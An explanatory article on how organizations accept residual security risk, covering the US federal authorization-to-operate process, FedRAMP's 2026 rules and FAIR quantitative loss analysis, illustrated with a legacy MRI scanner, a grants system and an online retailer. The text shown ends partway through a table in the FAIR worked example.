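# Signing off on residual security risk: authorization to operate, quantitative risk analysis, and whether the practice can carry over to frontier AI

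## What does it mean to accept a residual security risk?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organization has applied its security measures. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to operate with that risk rather than reduce it further, transfer it or avoid it. Across the US federal government and in many companies, a named person must make this decision in writing before a computer system goes into service.

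An MRI scanner may still produce good images but run on an operating system its maker no longer patches. Such machines are common. 24x7's *FBI Warns of Cyber Risks from Legacy Medical Devices* summarizes an FBI warning that device hardware can stay in use for 10 or even 30 years, while support for its software may end within months. A replacement may cost $1.5 million, and an interviewee in another 24x7 article doubted that any hospital would rush to spend that much because of an outdated operating system. Healthcare Brew's *Cybersecurity concerns plague medical devices, even in 2025* (2025) cites an FBI white paper's figure that 53% of connected hospital devices had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022.

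A *threat* is anything that could breach security and cause harm. For the scanner it might be ransomware, malicious software that locks up computers until the victim pays. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, and 24x7 uses it to illustrate the danger to unpatched devices. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit, here the unpatched flaw. A *control* is a technical or organizational measure that makes a loss less likely or less severe. The hospital cannot repair the operating system, but it can put the scanner behind a firewall, cut off remote access and monitor the traffic. IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, calls these compensating controls in its guidance *Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices* (2023), because they substitute for protection missing from the device's design.

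A *risk* links all of this to a consequence. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), want each risk written as a scenario that states who or what causes the event, which weakness lets it happen, what it affects and what harm follows. An example is "Ransomware arrives by email, reaches the scanner through an unpatched flaw and stops urgent scans for four days." "The scanner is old" is not enough, because it describes no event or harm.

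The simplest measure of such a scenario multiplies the loss by the probability that it happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that the outage would cost $400,000 and has a 20% chance of happening in a year if the hospital does nothing. The exposure is 0.20 × $400,000 = $80,000 a year. This is the *inherent risk*, the risk before controls. If the firewall and the other measures cut the chance to 5%, the exposure falls to $20,000 a year, which is the residual risk. Real estimates use ranges, which the FAIR model, a method for estimating losses, is designed to produce. The choice of unit matters as much as the arithmetic, because a $20,000 exposure can look trivial to a finance department even if the outage could delay a stroke patient's scan until it is too late. Quinn and colleagues encourage organizations to state risk in money wherever feasible, while the IMDRF guidance considers only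 harm to patients.

### The four responses

Quinn and colleagues give four possible responses to a risk: avoid, mitigate, transfer and accept. The hospital can avoid the risk by retiring the scanner, but then it loses the scans. It can mitigate the risk with controls that reduce it. It can transfer part of the risk by buying insurance, though an insurer cannot take over the loss of patients' trust. If it accepts the risk, it takes no further action except to monitor it. In practice the hospital combines these responses by building the firewall, perhaps buying insurance, and accepting the risk that remains.

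Transferring a security risk may well leave it with a party less able to manage it. IMDRF defines transfer as handing responsibility to a party "better able to mitigate the risk factor". But when a manufacturer ends support for a device, primary responsibility for its security passes to the hospital, and IMDRF acknowledges in the same guidance that organizations commonly lack the staff and money for the job.

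Two of the three definitions of *residual risk* in NIST's glossary cover the risk that remains after security measures or controls. The third covers what remains after any "risk responses", which would include insurance. But insurance reduces only the hospital's financial loss, not the patient's chance of a delayed scan. Similarly, signing an acceptance form changes who answers for the risk but not how large it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) excludes both transfer and acceptance from its definition of mitigation because neither reduces harm by itself.

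### Why nobody aims at zero

The most obvious reason to accept a residual risk is the cost of reducing it. Compensating controls take money and staff, and IMDRF advises hospitals to weigh that expense against the price and benefits of a new device. In the invented example, spending $50,000 a year on another control to remove a $20,000 exposure is not worthwhile unless the $20,000 estimate leaves out something important.

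Controls can also make work harder. Disconnecting a scanner from the network makes it safer, but much less useful to a doctor who needs the images on another floor. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's adviser on cybersecurity, told Healthcare Dive that there is a "constant tension" between securing a device, the economics of keeping it, and the need to have it on the network for urgent patients. Some controls also create new risks. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a second login step, which keeps intruders out but slows down staff who struggle with it.

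Attackers also learn new methods over time. IMDRF points out that some old devices had state-of-the-art protection when installed but now face threats that nobody foresaw. Even an organization with an unlimited budget could eliminate risk only until somebody found a new method of attack, and an evaluator could not confirm that no risk remained. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Computer Security Certification and Accreditation* (1983), from the agency that later became NIST, describes security as relative rather than absolute. It treats having to judge from incomplete information and partial understanding as a fundamental problem of security evaluation.

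Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, a nonprofit that shares security information among healthcare organizations, told Healthcare Brew that hospital IT teams used to take a "Hippocratic stance" that even one bad outcome is too many. They wanted to replace medical devices every three years, like laptops, which Englert thinks is often impractical. The stance is meant to protect patients, but a hospital that followed it strictly would withdraw a working scanner from people who need scans, which is also a bad outcome.

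The case against demanding zero risk does not establish how much risk is acceptable, and it is easy to abuse once a system is running. The National Bureau of Standards thought it unrealistic to let a single flaw shut down a critical application that had run for years. It expected serious flaws to delay new systems far more often than they would stop old ones. It also cited estimates that a security change costs at least thirty times as much in a running system as during development. If that is even roughly right, refusing a risk is least expensive before launch, which is a good part of the reason for requiring a signature then.

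### Accepting a risk and ignoring it

To an attacker, a scanner whose risk an executive has accepted looks exactly like a scanner that everyone forgot. The difference is in what the hospital knows and who answers for it. A real acceptance names the risk, the person, the reasons, the conditions and an end date. For the scanner it might read like this:

Suppose ransomware on a hospital's network could reach the MRI scanner in Room 4 through a flaw that the maker will not patch, and stop urgent scans for up to four days. The chief operating officer, who controls the replacement budget, accepts this risk because a replacement cannot arrive before spring and closing the room would send emergency patients to a hospital forty minutes away. As conditions of the acceptance, the scanner stays behind its own firewall with no remote access, the security team reviews its traffic daily, and staff rehearse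 sending patients elsewhere. The acceptance ends on June 30, or at once if the network changes or an intruder reaches the device.

A *risk owner* is the person answerable for a particular risk and for the decision to accept it. Quinn and colleagues distinguish the risk owner from the risk manager, who may run the response from day to day. The National Bureau of Standards added that the officials who sign must also have the authority to spend money on fixing the problem, since otherwise they "cannot realistically take responsibility" for the decision. For this reason, the technician who best understands the scanner's flaw is usually the wrong person to accept the risk.

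Writing down the reasons for accepting a risk lets others check them later. The fact that nothing has gone wrong so far needs particular care as a reason. According to the Bureau, years without a known attack may be valid evidence that the threat is small. But they don't show that nobody is exploiting the flaw now or will later, and with some flaws a single exploitation is enough to cause a disaster.

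Acceptance can come with conditions that limit it. The Bureau's examples include limiting a system to less sensitive data, removing its most vulnerable functions and granting a trial period before full approval. For a hospital that keeps a device past the end of support, IMDRF recommends a security program backed by senior leadership, an inventory that includes the device, continued monitoring for new threats and periodic review of whether to keep the device.

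That last item weakens over time. IMDRF warns that in organizations short of staff, old devices and their risks "can persist indefinitely", and an acceptance with no end date can make this look legitimate. The Bureau wanted a new decision after a significant change to the system, a serious violation, a troubling audit finding or the passage of time. In 1978, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, had set the maximum interval between decisions at three years. The Bureau suggested that one year might be necessary for highly sensitive systems.

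### Tolerance comes first

*Risk tolerance* is the amount of risk an organization has said in advance it is willing to take. Each decision to accept a particular risk is judged against that tolerance. Quinn and colleagues want senior leaders to set it, in measurable terms where possible. In one of their examples, leaders declare that the organization must avoid any risk that rates high on both likelihood and impact where the cost exceeds $500,000.

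The main international standard for managing information security, ISO/IEC 27001 (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2022), follows the same order. An organization sets its criteria for accepting risk, identifies the risks and their owners, analyzes the risks and compares the results with the criteria. After choosing its controls, it must get the risk owners to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. These are separate decisions, because an owner can think the plan is sensible and still refuse to accept the risk that remains. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27005 (2022), gives each decision its own clause.

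If the risk tolerance is set after the residual risk is known, a manager with a launch date to meet can set it just above that risk.

Acceptance is awkward when a risk exceeds tolerance but there is no good alternative, which may well be true of the scanner. On a strict reading of Quinn and colleagues, the owner can accept only risks within tolerance, and otherwise has to find more controls, share the loss or stop the activity. IMDRF is more permissive and recognizes that hospitals keep old devices because the market offers no viable replacement or they can't afford one. The two positions are compatible only if the decision goes up to the leaders who set the tolerance, and they either change it openly or grant an exception in their own names. If a department head signs anyway, that changes the hospital's tolerance without anyone else being told.

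### From accreditation to authorization

The US government developed this practice over about four decades. OMB's 1978 memorandum called for the security certification of sensitive computer applications, and the 1983 guideline explained how to do it in two steps. *Certification* was a technical evaluation of how well a system met its security requirements. The Bureau stressed that this evaluation produced a judgment, not a guarantee. *Accreditation* was management's official approval to operate, based on the certification and other considerations. The sample statement already contains nearly every part of the scanner's form above. In it, the official authorizes operation after "weighing the remaining residual risks against operational requirement", with space below for restrictions, corrective actions, a signature and a date.

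In December 1985 OMB replaced its memorandum with Appendix III of a policy document, Circular A-130. When OMB (1996) revised the appendix, it explained that the earlier rules had suited centralized computers running mostly custom-built software, and that computing had since changed. In the appendix, OMB required that a management official authorize the use of each general support system in writing and that agencies review the controls at least every three years.

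Congress then put the policy into law, beginning with a security act in 2000. OMB told agencies that this act "essentially codifies" the appendix, apart from new annual reviews, annual reporting and a role for each agency's inspector general. The Federal Information Security Management Act followed in 2002 as part of the E-Government Act, and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act in 2014. OMB drew on both laws when it drafted a further revision of the appendix. The government withdrew the National Bureau of Standards guideline in February 2005. Agencies now work from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), in which the accreditation has become an authorization to operate.

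The signer's title also changed, as did the range of risks the signer accepts. NIST's glossary gives several definitions of *authorizing official*, the senior official who formally assumes responsibility for running a system "at an acceptable level of risk". Some cover only risk to the agency and to individuals. The definition from OMB's 2016 circular adds risk to other organizations and the nation, so one official now accepts risk on behalf of many people who will never see the form.

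The old division between certifier and accreditor survives under newer names because every sign-off involves deciding whether the risk is low enough and who has the authority to make that judgment. Engineers can supply most of the evidence about the risk, but someone with the authority to refuse has to make the decision.

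## How does a US federal official authorize a system to operate?

An authorization to operate, or ATO, is a federal official's written decision that a computer system may run at a stated level of risk. OMB requires agencies to reach this decision through NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps. The authorizing official signs at the sixth step, often after others have worked on the case for months.

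Suppose an agency is building a website where people apply for disaster-relief grants. Applicants upload their bank details and proof of address, and staff approve or reject the applications. Every night the system sends a file of approved payments to an old mainframe, which issues them. The website runs on a commercial cloud service.

### The seven steps

In the *prepare* step, the agency assigns roles, sets its risk tolerance and decides where the system begins and ends. The grants system consists of the website, its database and the link to the mainframe. The mainframe has its own authorization.

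The system owner, the official responsible for building and running the system, then *categorizes* it by how much harm would follow if someone stole, altered or blocked access to its information. The ratings are low, moderate and high, and a system with several parts takes the rating of its most sensitive part. Stolen bank details or a week without applications would do serious but probably not catastrophic harm, so the grants system is moderate-impact.

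Next the owner *selects* controls from NIST's catalog of more than 1,000 to suit the system's rating, and *implements* them. An assessor *assesses* whether the controls work, and the authorizing official decides whether to *authorize* the system to run. The agency then *monitors* the system for changes until it retires the system.

In *Outpaced*, a policy brief on military authorizations, Carroll (2026) concludes that the first half of the process takes a disproportionate share of the time when a program seeks its first ATO. Program managers may spend months finding an official with the authority and time to consider their system, then more months learning which controls that official cares about. Carroll found no baseline data on how long authorizations take, so the conclusion rests on practitioners' accounts.

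### The authorization package

NIST divides the authorize step into five tasks. In the first, the system owner assembles the authorization package and submits it to the official. The main documents are:

- The security and privacy plans, for which the system owner is responsible. They set out the system's requirements and the controls that meet them, including planned controls and any that the system inherits from elsewhere in the agency.
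- The assessment reports, which the assessor writes. They give the evidence on whether each control is in place, works as intended and has the desired effect, and they may recommend repairs.
- The plan of action and milestones, which the system owner draws up. It lists the known weaknesses and what the owner will do about them, with a date for each repair.
- An executive summary, which picks out the risks that the official most needs to understand.

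The official can ask for more, such as a contingency plan. Because the grants system holds personal information, the agency's senior privacy official must also review the package before anyone accepts the risk.

Suppose the assessor finds three weaknesses in the grants system. A contractor's maintenance page is open to the internet and requires only a password. The database sends its activity logs to the security team once a day, so an intruder might go unnoticed for a day. The payment file crosses the agency's internal network without encryption because the mainframe is too old to decrypt it.

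If the owner fixes one of these weaknesses before the decision, the assessor tests it again and adds the new result to the report. Under NIST's guidance, the original finding stays in the report so that later readers can see what was wrong and what the owner fixed.

According to Carroll, one military authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and can't know all the technology in depth, so even a good package may not be reviewed well. Complete and familiar paperwork then becomes a proxy for security, and a package that "looks right" is easier to get approved whether or not the system is safe.

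### From findings to a risk decision

The second task is to determine the risk. The authorizing official, or a representative, reviews the package with the agency's senior security officer and, where personal information is involved, its privacy official. The official also hears from whoever oversees risk across the agency, since a system owner may not know that other systems depend on the same database. NIST asks for a determination that reflects the agency's risk tolerance but does not require a probability or a sum of money, so two careful officials could read the same package and disagree.

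The third task is to choose a response to each risk. If the official wants a weakness repaired, the repair goes into the plan of action and milestones. If the official accepts the risk, the finding stays in the assessment report, and the agency monitors it in case the threat, vulnerability, likelihood or impact changes.

The official deals first with the grants system's maintenance page. Anyone on the internet can try to log in there, and one stolen password would give an intruder access to the whole database. The official could refuse to sign until the contractor adds a second login step, but hurricane season is about to start. The agency can instead close the page to the internet that same afternoon if the contractor's staff agree to work temporarily from the agency's office. That removes most of the danger, so the official can let the system open and set a short deadline for the permanent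 repair.

The logging delay can wait longer, because it lets nobody in. It gives more time to an intruder who has already found another way.

The decision about the payment file is harder, because a new mainframe is two years away and paying grants by hand would leave families waiting. An attacker could reach the file only from inside the agency's network, but could then redirect grant money. The official accepts this risk, with conditions that make tampering more difficult and easier to detect.

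### Who may sign

The fourth task is the authorization decision, which only the authorizing official can make. A designated representative may coordinate the work, analyze the risk and even choose responses on the official's behalf, but may not sign the authorization document, because signing it is the act of accepting the risk. NIST also reserves the authorizing official's role for government personnel, as an inherently governmental function. A contractor may test the grants system's controls but may not decide that the remaining risk to applicants is acceptable.

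The stated purpose of this step is accountability, which matters more because the official also accepts risk on behalf of people outside the agency. A federal official answers to the head of the agency, who is legally responsible for protecting its information, while a contractor answers to its own management and the terms of a contract. If the official could delegate the decision, the person who signed might have no power to delay the launch.

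NIST therefore wants officials senior enough to understand and accept the risk, and expects them typically to oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work it supports. Agencies fill the role differently. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives it to the chief information officer. Carroll describes military authorizing officials who aren't responsible for a program's budget or for delivering it on time. They can demand expensive controls without giving anything up for them. They are also safer if they refuse or ask for more documents, because they can be blamed for a breach but usually not for a delay. This arrangement falls short of the spending authority that the National Bureau of Standards wanted signers to have.

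### The signed letter

An authorization decision contains the decision, its terms and conditions, an end date or a schedule of reviews, and any events that would prompt a new look. The letter for the grants system might read:

> The Deputy Administrator for Relief Programs authorizes the Relief Grants System to operate for 18 months from today. The system owner will add a second login step to the maintenance page within 10 days and keep the page closed to the internet until then. Within 90 days, the system owner will start sending database logs to the security team in real time. The Deputy Administrator accepts the risk that someone inside the agency's network could read or alter the payment file, provided that the file travels on a dedicated line and staff confirm every changed account number by telephone before the mainframe pays. The Deputy Administrator will review this decision immediately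 if the agency moves the file to another line, an intruder reaches the internal network, or staff find an altered payment.

The system owner must acknowledge and carry out these terms, and the official must keep verifying that the owner does so. If a network engineer reroutes the payment file over a shared line to save money, the website will look the same to its users, but the agency will be running a different risk from the one the official accepted.

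The fifth task is to report the decision, along with any serious weaknesses, to the officials who oversee risk across the agency. Those officials can then notice if ten authorizing officials have each accepted a small risk that depends on the same old mainframe. NIST treated the response, the decision and the report as a single task until its 2018 revision, when it separated them to draw attention to each.

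### Other decisions the official can make

An ATO is one of four kinds of decision in NIST's framework. Another, the *common control authorization*, covers protections that many systems share, such as the guards and locks at a data center. The official responsible for those protections accepts their risk once, and the systems in the building inherit the protections. The owner of the grants system does not have to retest the locks, but the official who authorizes that system still needs to know what condition the locks are in.

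An *authorization to use* lets one agency rely on a package that another organization produced for a system with a valid federal authorization. If a second agency wants to take applications through the grants system, its own official reviews the existing package and considers how old the results are and whether the new use is more sensitive. The official can ask for more controls or add some locally. The official then signs a statement accepting the risk to the second agency's information, and bears the same responsibility as someone who signs an ATO. This decision needs no end date as long as the original authorization remains valid and the second agency still accepts the risk.

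The last possibility is a *denial of authorization*, which the official issues when a risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it quickly enough. A new system then stays out of service, and one already running must stop. An official can also rescind an earlier authorization if the owner breaks its terms or lets the monitoring lapse.

An official can authorize a system with conditions instead of fully approving or denying it. For example, the official can authorize a few weeks of live testing, limit the system to a small number of users, or switch off functions that the test does not need.

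### End dates and ongoing authorization

In the traditional arrangement, the official sets an end date, after which the system needs a new authorization. Carroll reports that military ATOs can last up to three years, though an official may allow only one year if the program has no funding beyond that.

Software changes much faster. If the grants team releases a new version every week, the website will go through about 78 versions in 18 months, but the package the official signed describes only the first. Katie Arrington, then the Defense Department's acting chief information officer, made the same complaint in a remark that Carroll quotes: "Everything is like a snapshot in time, it's a static moment." The package may even be out of date before it is signed, if it has waited months for the official's review.

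NIST's alternative to an authorization with a fixed end date is *ongoing authorization*. The official reviews current information about the system on a set schedule and whenever certain events occur, and decides each time whether the risk is still acceptable. The agency may choose how formally the official records this decision, but any acceptance of the risk must be explicit.

An agency can make this change only if the system has passed a complete initial review and the agency has a monitoring program that checks the controls often and thoroughly enough. NIST considers the change impractical unless software does a substantial part of the monitoring, and suggests that agencies might start with low-impact systems. For a moderate-impact system like the grants website, the people who produce and analyze the monitoring information must also meet the agency's independence requirements.

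A new threat, a significant change to the system or a rise in the number of weaknesses can prompt a review. The arrival of a new authorizing official can also prompt one. The new official must read the current package and decide whether to personally accept the risk, so that the system doesn't keep running on the authority of someone who has left. An official who finds the risk acceptable signs a new or updated decision. Otherwise, the official can begin a reauthorization or impose new terms without extending the original end date.

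The definition of "significant change" is a weak point. NIST defines it as a change likely to have a substantive effect on the system's security or privacy, but leaves each agency to set the criteria. A new operating system might or might not qualify. Carroll describes the resulting dilemma for a program manager with an urgent update, who can either release it on a generous reading of the rule or leave users without the fix for months until an overworked official reviews it.

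Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll finds that agencies rarely achieve it, partly because it requires the same few staff who review new systems, and that officials instead grant authorizations lasting one to three years.

### How FedRAMP shares a review without sharing the risk

Hundreds of agencies may use the same cloud service, and it would be wasteful for each one to inspect the provider's data centers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the service once and makes the evidence available to all of them. Under the U.S. Code, the assessment in a FedRAMP package is presumed adequate for an agency's own authorization decision. Under the same provision, the agency remains responsible for its own security.

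For the grants website, FedRAMP's evidence might show that the provider encrypts its disks and controls who enters its buildings, but it cannot show whether the agency has left a folder of bank details open to the public, because the agency controls that setting. FedRAMP therefore tells agencies never to issue an ATO for a cloud service alone. They should authorize their own system, which includes the service, and their official accepts the risk of that particular use. The agency reads the provider's package, configures the service, documents its own controls and completes its authorization before it starts using the service.

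In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP complains that far too many people in and out of government mistook a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk across all agencies. It now calls the result a *certification* to distinguish it from an agency's authorization.

### FedRAMP's 2026 rules

The new name is part of a set of Consolidated Rules that took effect in July 2026 and become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, though some requirements have different dates. Under the older path to certification, known as Rev5, providers wrote long documents against NIST's catalog of controls. The new path, called 20x, is no longer a pilot and relies more on evidence that software can collect and check. In *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP scheduled the first 20x applications for August 3 and most of the rest for August 31. It will stop accepting new Rev5 applications after June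 11, 2027, but existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

Certification classes A to D replace the old low, moderate and high labels for cloud services. FedRAMP describes Class A as a pilot level, Class B as low and Class C as moderate. The 20x pilot for Class D, the top class, was still to come when the rules came out in June. The class indicates how much evidence the agency can expect from the provider and how rigorous that evidence is. The agency must still categorize its own system, so a Class C certificate does not determine the rating of the grants website.

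Even Rev5 providers must move their evidence from Word and Excel templates to structured files that software can read, and fill them with automatically collected data where possible. A record of the security decisions the provider has made replaces the system security plan. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) that providers must also report every quarter and give notice of significant changes. A provider that fails to keep this up loses its certification.

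An agency's official should get fresher information this way, but may also have more to judge. *Time for a Change*, by another law firm, Crowell & Moring, points out that providers will now largely define and justify their own security methods instead of following precise instructions. For example, FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal data in a cloud service is sensitive enough to need government-validated encryption. Providers document where they use it, and each agency must decide whether that is enough for its own data.

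FedRAMP has also replaced the plan of action and milestones for cloud providers with a list of "Accepted Weaknesses". Its reason, given in *What's Changing in 2026*, is that providers mostly used the plans to accept weaknesses for long periods anyway. If so, many agency officials had been reading a list of promised repairs that was really a list of risks they would be accepting. The new label is more accurate, but it doesn't fix the weaknesses. Agencies still keep their own plans for the weaknesses they are responsible for.

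Providers must adopt new rules on vulnerabilities sooner than FedRAMP had intended. On June 10, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to prioritize repairs by whether a flaw is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to exploit it, whether they can automate the attack, and how much technical damage it would do. FedRAMP had planned to give providers until June 2027 to adopt similar rules, followed by a grace period. Six days after CISA's order, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date to December 7, 2026, and called the monthly scans that most Rev5 providers still relied on "insufficient".

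Under the new rules, a provider must determine whether attackers can reach a flaw from the internet and whether they are likely to be able to exploit it. It must assume they can automate the attack unless it has evidence otherwise. Flaws already under attack have fixed repair deadlines, with an exception for valid technical reasons. A provider that misses the December date can keep its certification until March 7, 2027, under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will tell all agencies about the plan. After March 7, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

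In *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), FedRAMP advises agencies to filter the reports with software and, in most cases, to look only at overdue or accepted vulnerabilities above a certain level of potential impact. This is sensible for an authorizing official with hundreds of systems, but it makes the official depend heavily on the provider's own rating of each flaw. Under *Agency Use* (2026), if something in the reports worries the official enough to make withdrawal of the agency's ATO likely, the agency must notify FedRAMP so that other agencies can learn of the problem.

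### The Defense Department's move to continuous authorization

The Defense Department (also called the Department of War by the current administration) has been trying to move away from periodic sign-offs for longer. In 2018 an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run obtained a continuous ATO. Carroll explains that the official authorized the unit's development pipeline, the series of automated builds and tests that each change passes through, instead of one fixed version of the software. Developers could then release updates without a new authorization for each.

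An official who authorizes a pipeline accepts the risk of software that nobody has written yet. That can be reasonable if the tests would catch a dangerous change and someone can quickly shut down anything dangerous that they miss. The department's 2024 criteria for continuous authorization reflect this by requiring a system's team to monitor the controls continuously, actively defend against attacks and follow development practices that build security checks into each release.

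In September 2025 the department announced a broader reform, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. MeriTalk reported in *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* that it replaces the department's version of the Risk Management Framework. But the department's chart, in DOD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches the phases to the framework's steps and places authorization under onboarding. The biggest change comes after authorization, when automated dashboards and alerts track the risk in real time. If the risk is high, a watch officer decides whether to disconnect the system, so in the most urgent cases both the officer on duty and the senior official who accepted the risk have the power to stop it.

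Congress has tried to change the incentives. Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires department-wide deadlines for authorizations, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal them. The department must also report to Congress twice a year on its decisions and denials. Carroll considers this the only reform so far that holds officials accountable for being slow. It may correct a bias toward refusal, but an official under a deadline could also sign a package without understanding it.

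As of August 2026, Carroll thought it was too early to judge whether the new construct works. It seems to suit cloud software that can inherit most of its controls from an approved platform, and to be less useful for equipment in the field, such as drones. Continuous authorization also doesn't make the first approval easier. The owner of a new system still has to find an official, satisfy that official's requirements and wait in line for a signature.

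## How does FAIR turn a security risk into a range of losses?

NIST asks an authorizing official to weigh a system's risk against the agency's tolerance, but does not require the official to quantify that risk. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a model for doing so. An analyst estimates how often a particular kind of loss will happen and how much each one will cost, then combines the estimates into a range of possible losses for the year.

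Jack Jones began developing FAIR in 2001, when he was head of information security at Nationwide Insurance. In *Preface by Jack Jones*, he recalls asking senior executives for a bigger budget. One of them asked how much risk the company had, and how much less it would have if it spent the millions of dollars he wanted. Jones could have talked at length about threats and vulnerabilities, but he had only "lame" answers to those two questions.

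The Open Group, a consortium that writes technology standards, later adopted the model. Its *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines the terms and how they fit together, and its *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* sets out how to carry out an analysis. The standards first appeared in 2009 and 2013 respectively, and the current versions date from November 2021. The FAIR Institute, a nonprofit that Jones helped to found, publishes its own version of the model, most recently *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025). In *Expanding the FAIR Vision*, Tucker, the institute's managing director, calls the Open Group and FAIR Institute versions "materially identical" apart from one term.

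### The branches of the model

Suppose an online retailer keeps its customers' names, addresses and order histories in a database. Criminals sometimes try to get in with passwords stolen from the retailer's staff. With invented figures, the model looks like this:

| Factor | What it measures | The retailer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | Attempts per year | 2 |
| Vulnerability | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% |
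| Loss event frequency | Successful attempts per year | 2 × 10% = 0.2 |
| Primary loss | Direct cost of each success | $0.4 million |
| Secondary loss | Further cost if outsiders react | $3 million, in 30% of cases |

*Threat event frequency* counts attempts whether or not they succeed. If the retailer has no record of attempts, an analyst can estimate how often criminals come across the login page and how likely they are to attack it when they do. Criminals are less likely to attack if they think the data is worth little, the work is hard or the police will catch them.

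The two versions differ in what they call the probability that an attempt causes a loss. The Open Group calls it "vulnerability". The FAIR Institute calls it "susceptibility" to avoid confusion, because most security staff use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw, such as the scanner's unpatched operating system.

The simplest way to estimate vulnerability is to divide past successful attacks by past attempts. Without such a record, the analyst compares the attackers' capability with the strength of the controls, expressing both as percentiles of all attackers. If the retailer's login stops everyone up to the 90th percentile and the attackers are a representative sample, 10% of attempts succeed. If only the more skilled half of attackers target this retailer, 20% succeed. However, nobody can measure attackers' skill directly, and The Open Group acknowledges that security controls have no scale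 of force as well defined as the one for a rope's strength.

*Primary loss* is the direct cost of the event to the retailer. It includes investigating the theft, rebuilding the database and paying staff who can't work in the meantime. *Secondary loss* comes from the reactions of customers, regulators or others, who may sue, impose fines or shop elsewhere. It can't happen without a primary loss, so the analyst estimates its probability given that one has occurred. In the example, 30% of thefts lead to a reaction that costs another $3 million.

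The Open Group sorts these costs into six forms: lost productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damaged reputation. The list helps analysts avoid leaving something out or counting it twice. If the website goes down for an afternoon, some customers will place their orders the next day, so the analyst should count only the sales that never happen.

Two of the definitions leave out things a reader might expect a measure of risk to include. A theft that nobody has noticed counts only as a threat event, because the organization can't respond to a loss or put a value on it until somebody observes it. The model also counts only losses to the organization that owns the data, so the theft of a customer's identity adds to the figure only if the retailer ends up paying for it.

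### From a loss scenario to an estimate

The Open Group divides a FAIR analysis into five stages. The analyst defines the loss scenario, estimates how often it will happen, estimates what it will cost, combines the estimates, and models the effect of adding or changing controls.

Like the scenarios that Quinn and colleagues ask for, a loss scenario has to describe an event and the harm it causes. Jones says in an ITSPmagazine interview, *A Dialogue with Jack Jones, Co-Founder and EVP Research and Development, RiskLens*, that audiences invariably count weak passwords and cyber criminals as risks, though neither describes an event and its harm. The retailer's scenario could read: "Criminals use a stolen staff password to copy the customer database, and the retailer has to investigate, notify its customers and possibly pay fines and damages."

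A scenario should cover one kind of loss. If the criminals might instead lock the database and demand a ransom, the analyst should estimate that loss separately, because it would include sales lost while the website was down. Attackers who differ greatly in skill or in how often they attack should also have separate scenarios. Several narrow analyses often take less time than a single broad one.

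In the next two stages, the analyst looks for the simplest estimate that is good enough for the decision. A retailer with years of theft records can estimate the loss event frequency directly. A retailer choosing between two login systems needs to go a level deeper, because the choice changes the chance that an attempt succeeds. Going deeper without better data just adds guesses. The analyst should record the source of each estimate and the assumptions behind it, so that someone who disagrees with the result can find the estimate or assumption they dispute.

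### Calibrated ranges

Analysts can rarely say that a theft will cost exactly $400,000, so they give a range, along with a most likely value or a shape that shows which parts of the range are more probable. The Open Group wants ranges wide enough to contain the true value 90% of the time, with a 5% chance that it falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. An analyst who can do this reliably is *calibrated*.

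Analysts can train themselves to give ranges that they are 90% confident contain the true value. They start with an absurdly wide range, such as $1,000 to $1 billion for the direct cost of a theft, and bring in each end until they start to doubt it. Then they test the range with an imaginary bet, which The Open Group takes from the writer Douglas Hubbard. The analyst can either win $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range or spin a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% confident and should widen the range. The range reflects 90% confidence when the analyst has no preference between the two bets.

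The test shows whether a range matches the analyst's confidence, but a confident analyst can still be wrong, and it takes evidence to show how often such estimates are accurate. A very wide range is easy to get right but may be useless. The Open Group calls an estimate "usefully precise" when making it narrower would not change the decision. If the new login is worth buying whether a theft costs $1 million or $2 million, the analyst doesn't need to narrow the range further.

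### The retailer's decision, worked through

The fixed values in the table are enough to see how the arithmetic works. The mean loss per theft is the primary loss plus 30% of the secondary loss:

$0.4 million + 0.30 × $3 million = $1.3 million

At 0.2 thefts a year, the expected loss is 0.2 × $1.3 million = $260,000 a year. This is an average over many years, in most of which the retailer loses nothing and occasionally loses $0.4 million or $3.4 million.

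To estimate how often bad years occur, the analyst needs a model of how thefts are spread over time. A Poisson distribution gives the chance of any number of thefts in a year if they happen independently at a steady average rate. With an average of 0.2 thefts a year, about 82% of years have no theft, 16% have one and just under 2% have more.

A loss of more than $3 million almost always requires a theft that outsiders react to, since it would take eight of the cheaper thefts in one year to cost as much. Thefts that outsiders react to happen at an average rate of 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 a year. In a Poisson model, the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−rate), so the chance of losing more than $3 million in a year is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 5.8%.

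Now suppose the retailer can buy physical security keys, which staff must plug in when they log in. The keys cost $120,000 a year and cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10% to 4%.

| | Without the keys | With the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts per year | 0.2 | 0.08 |
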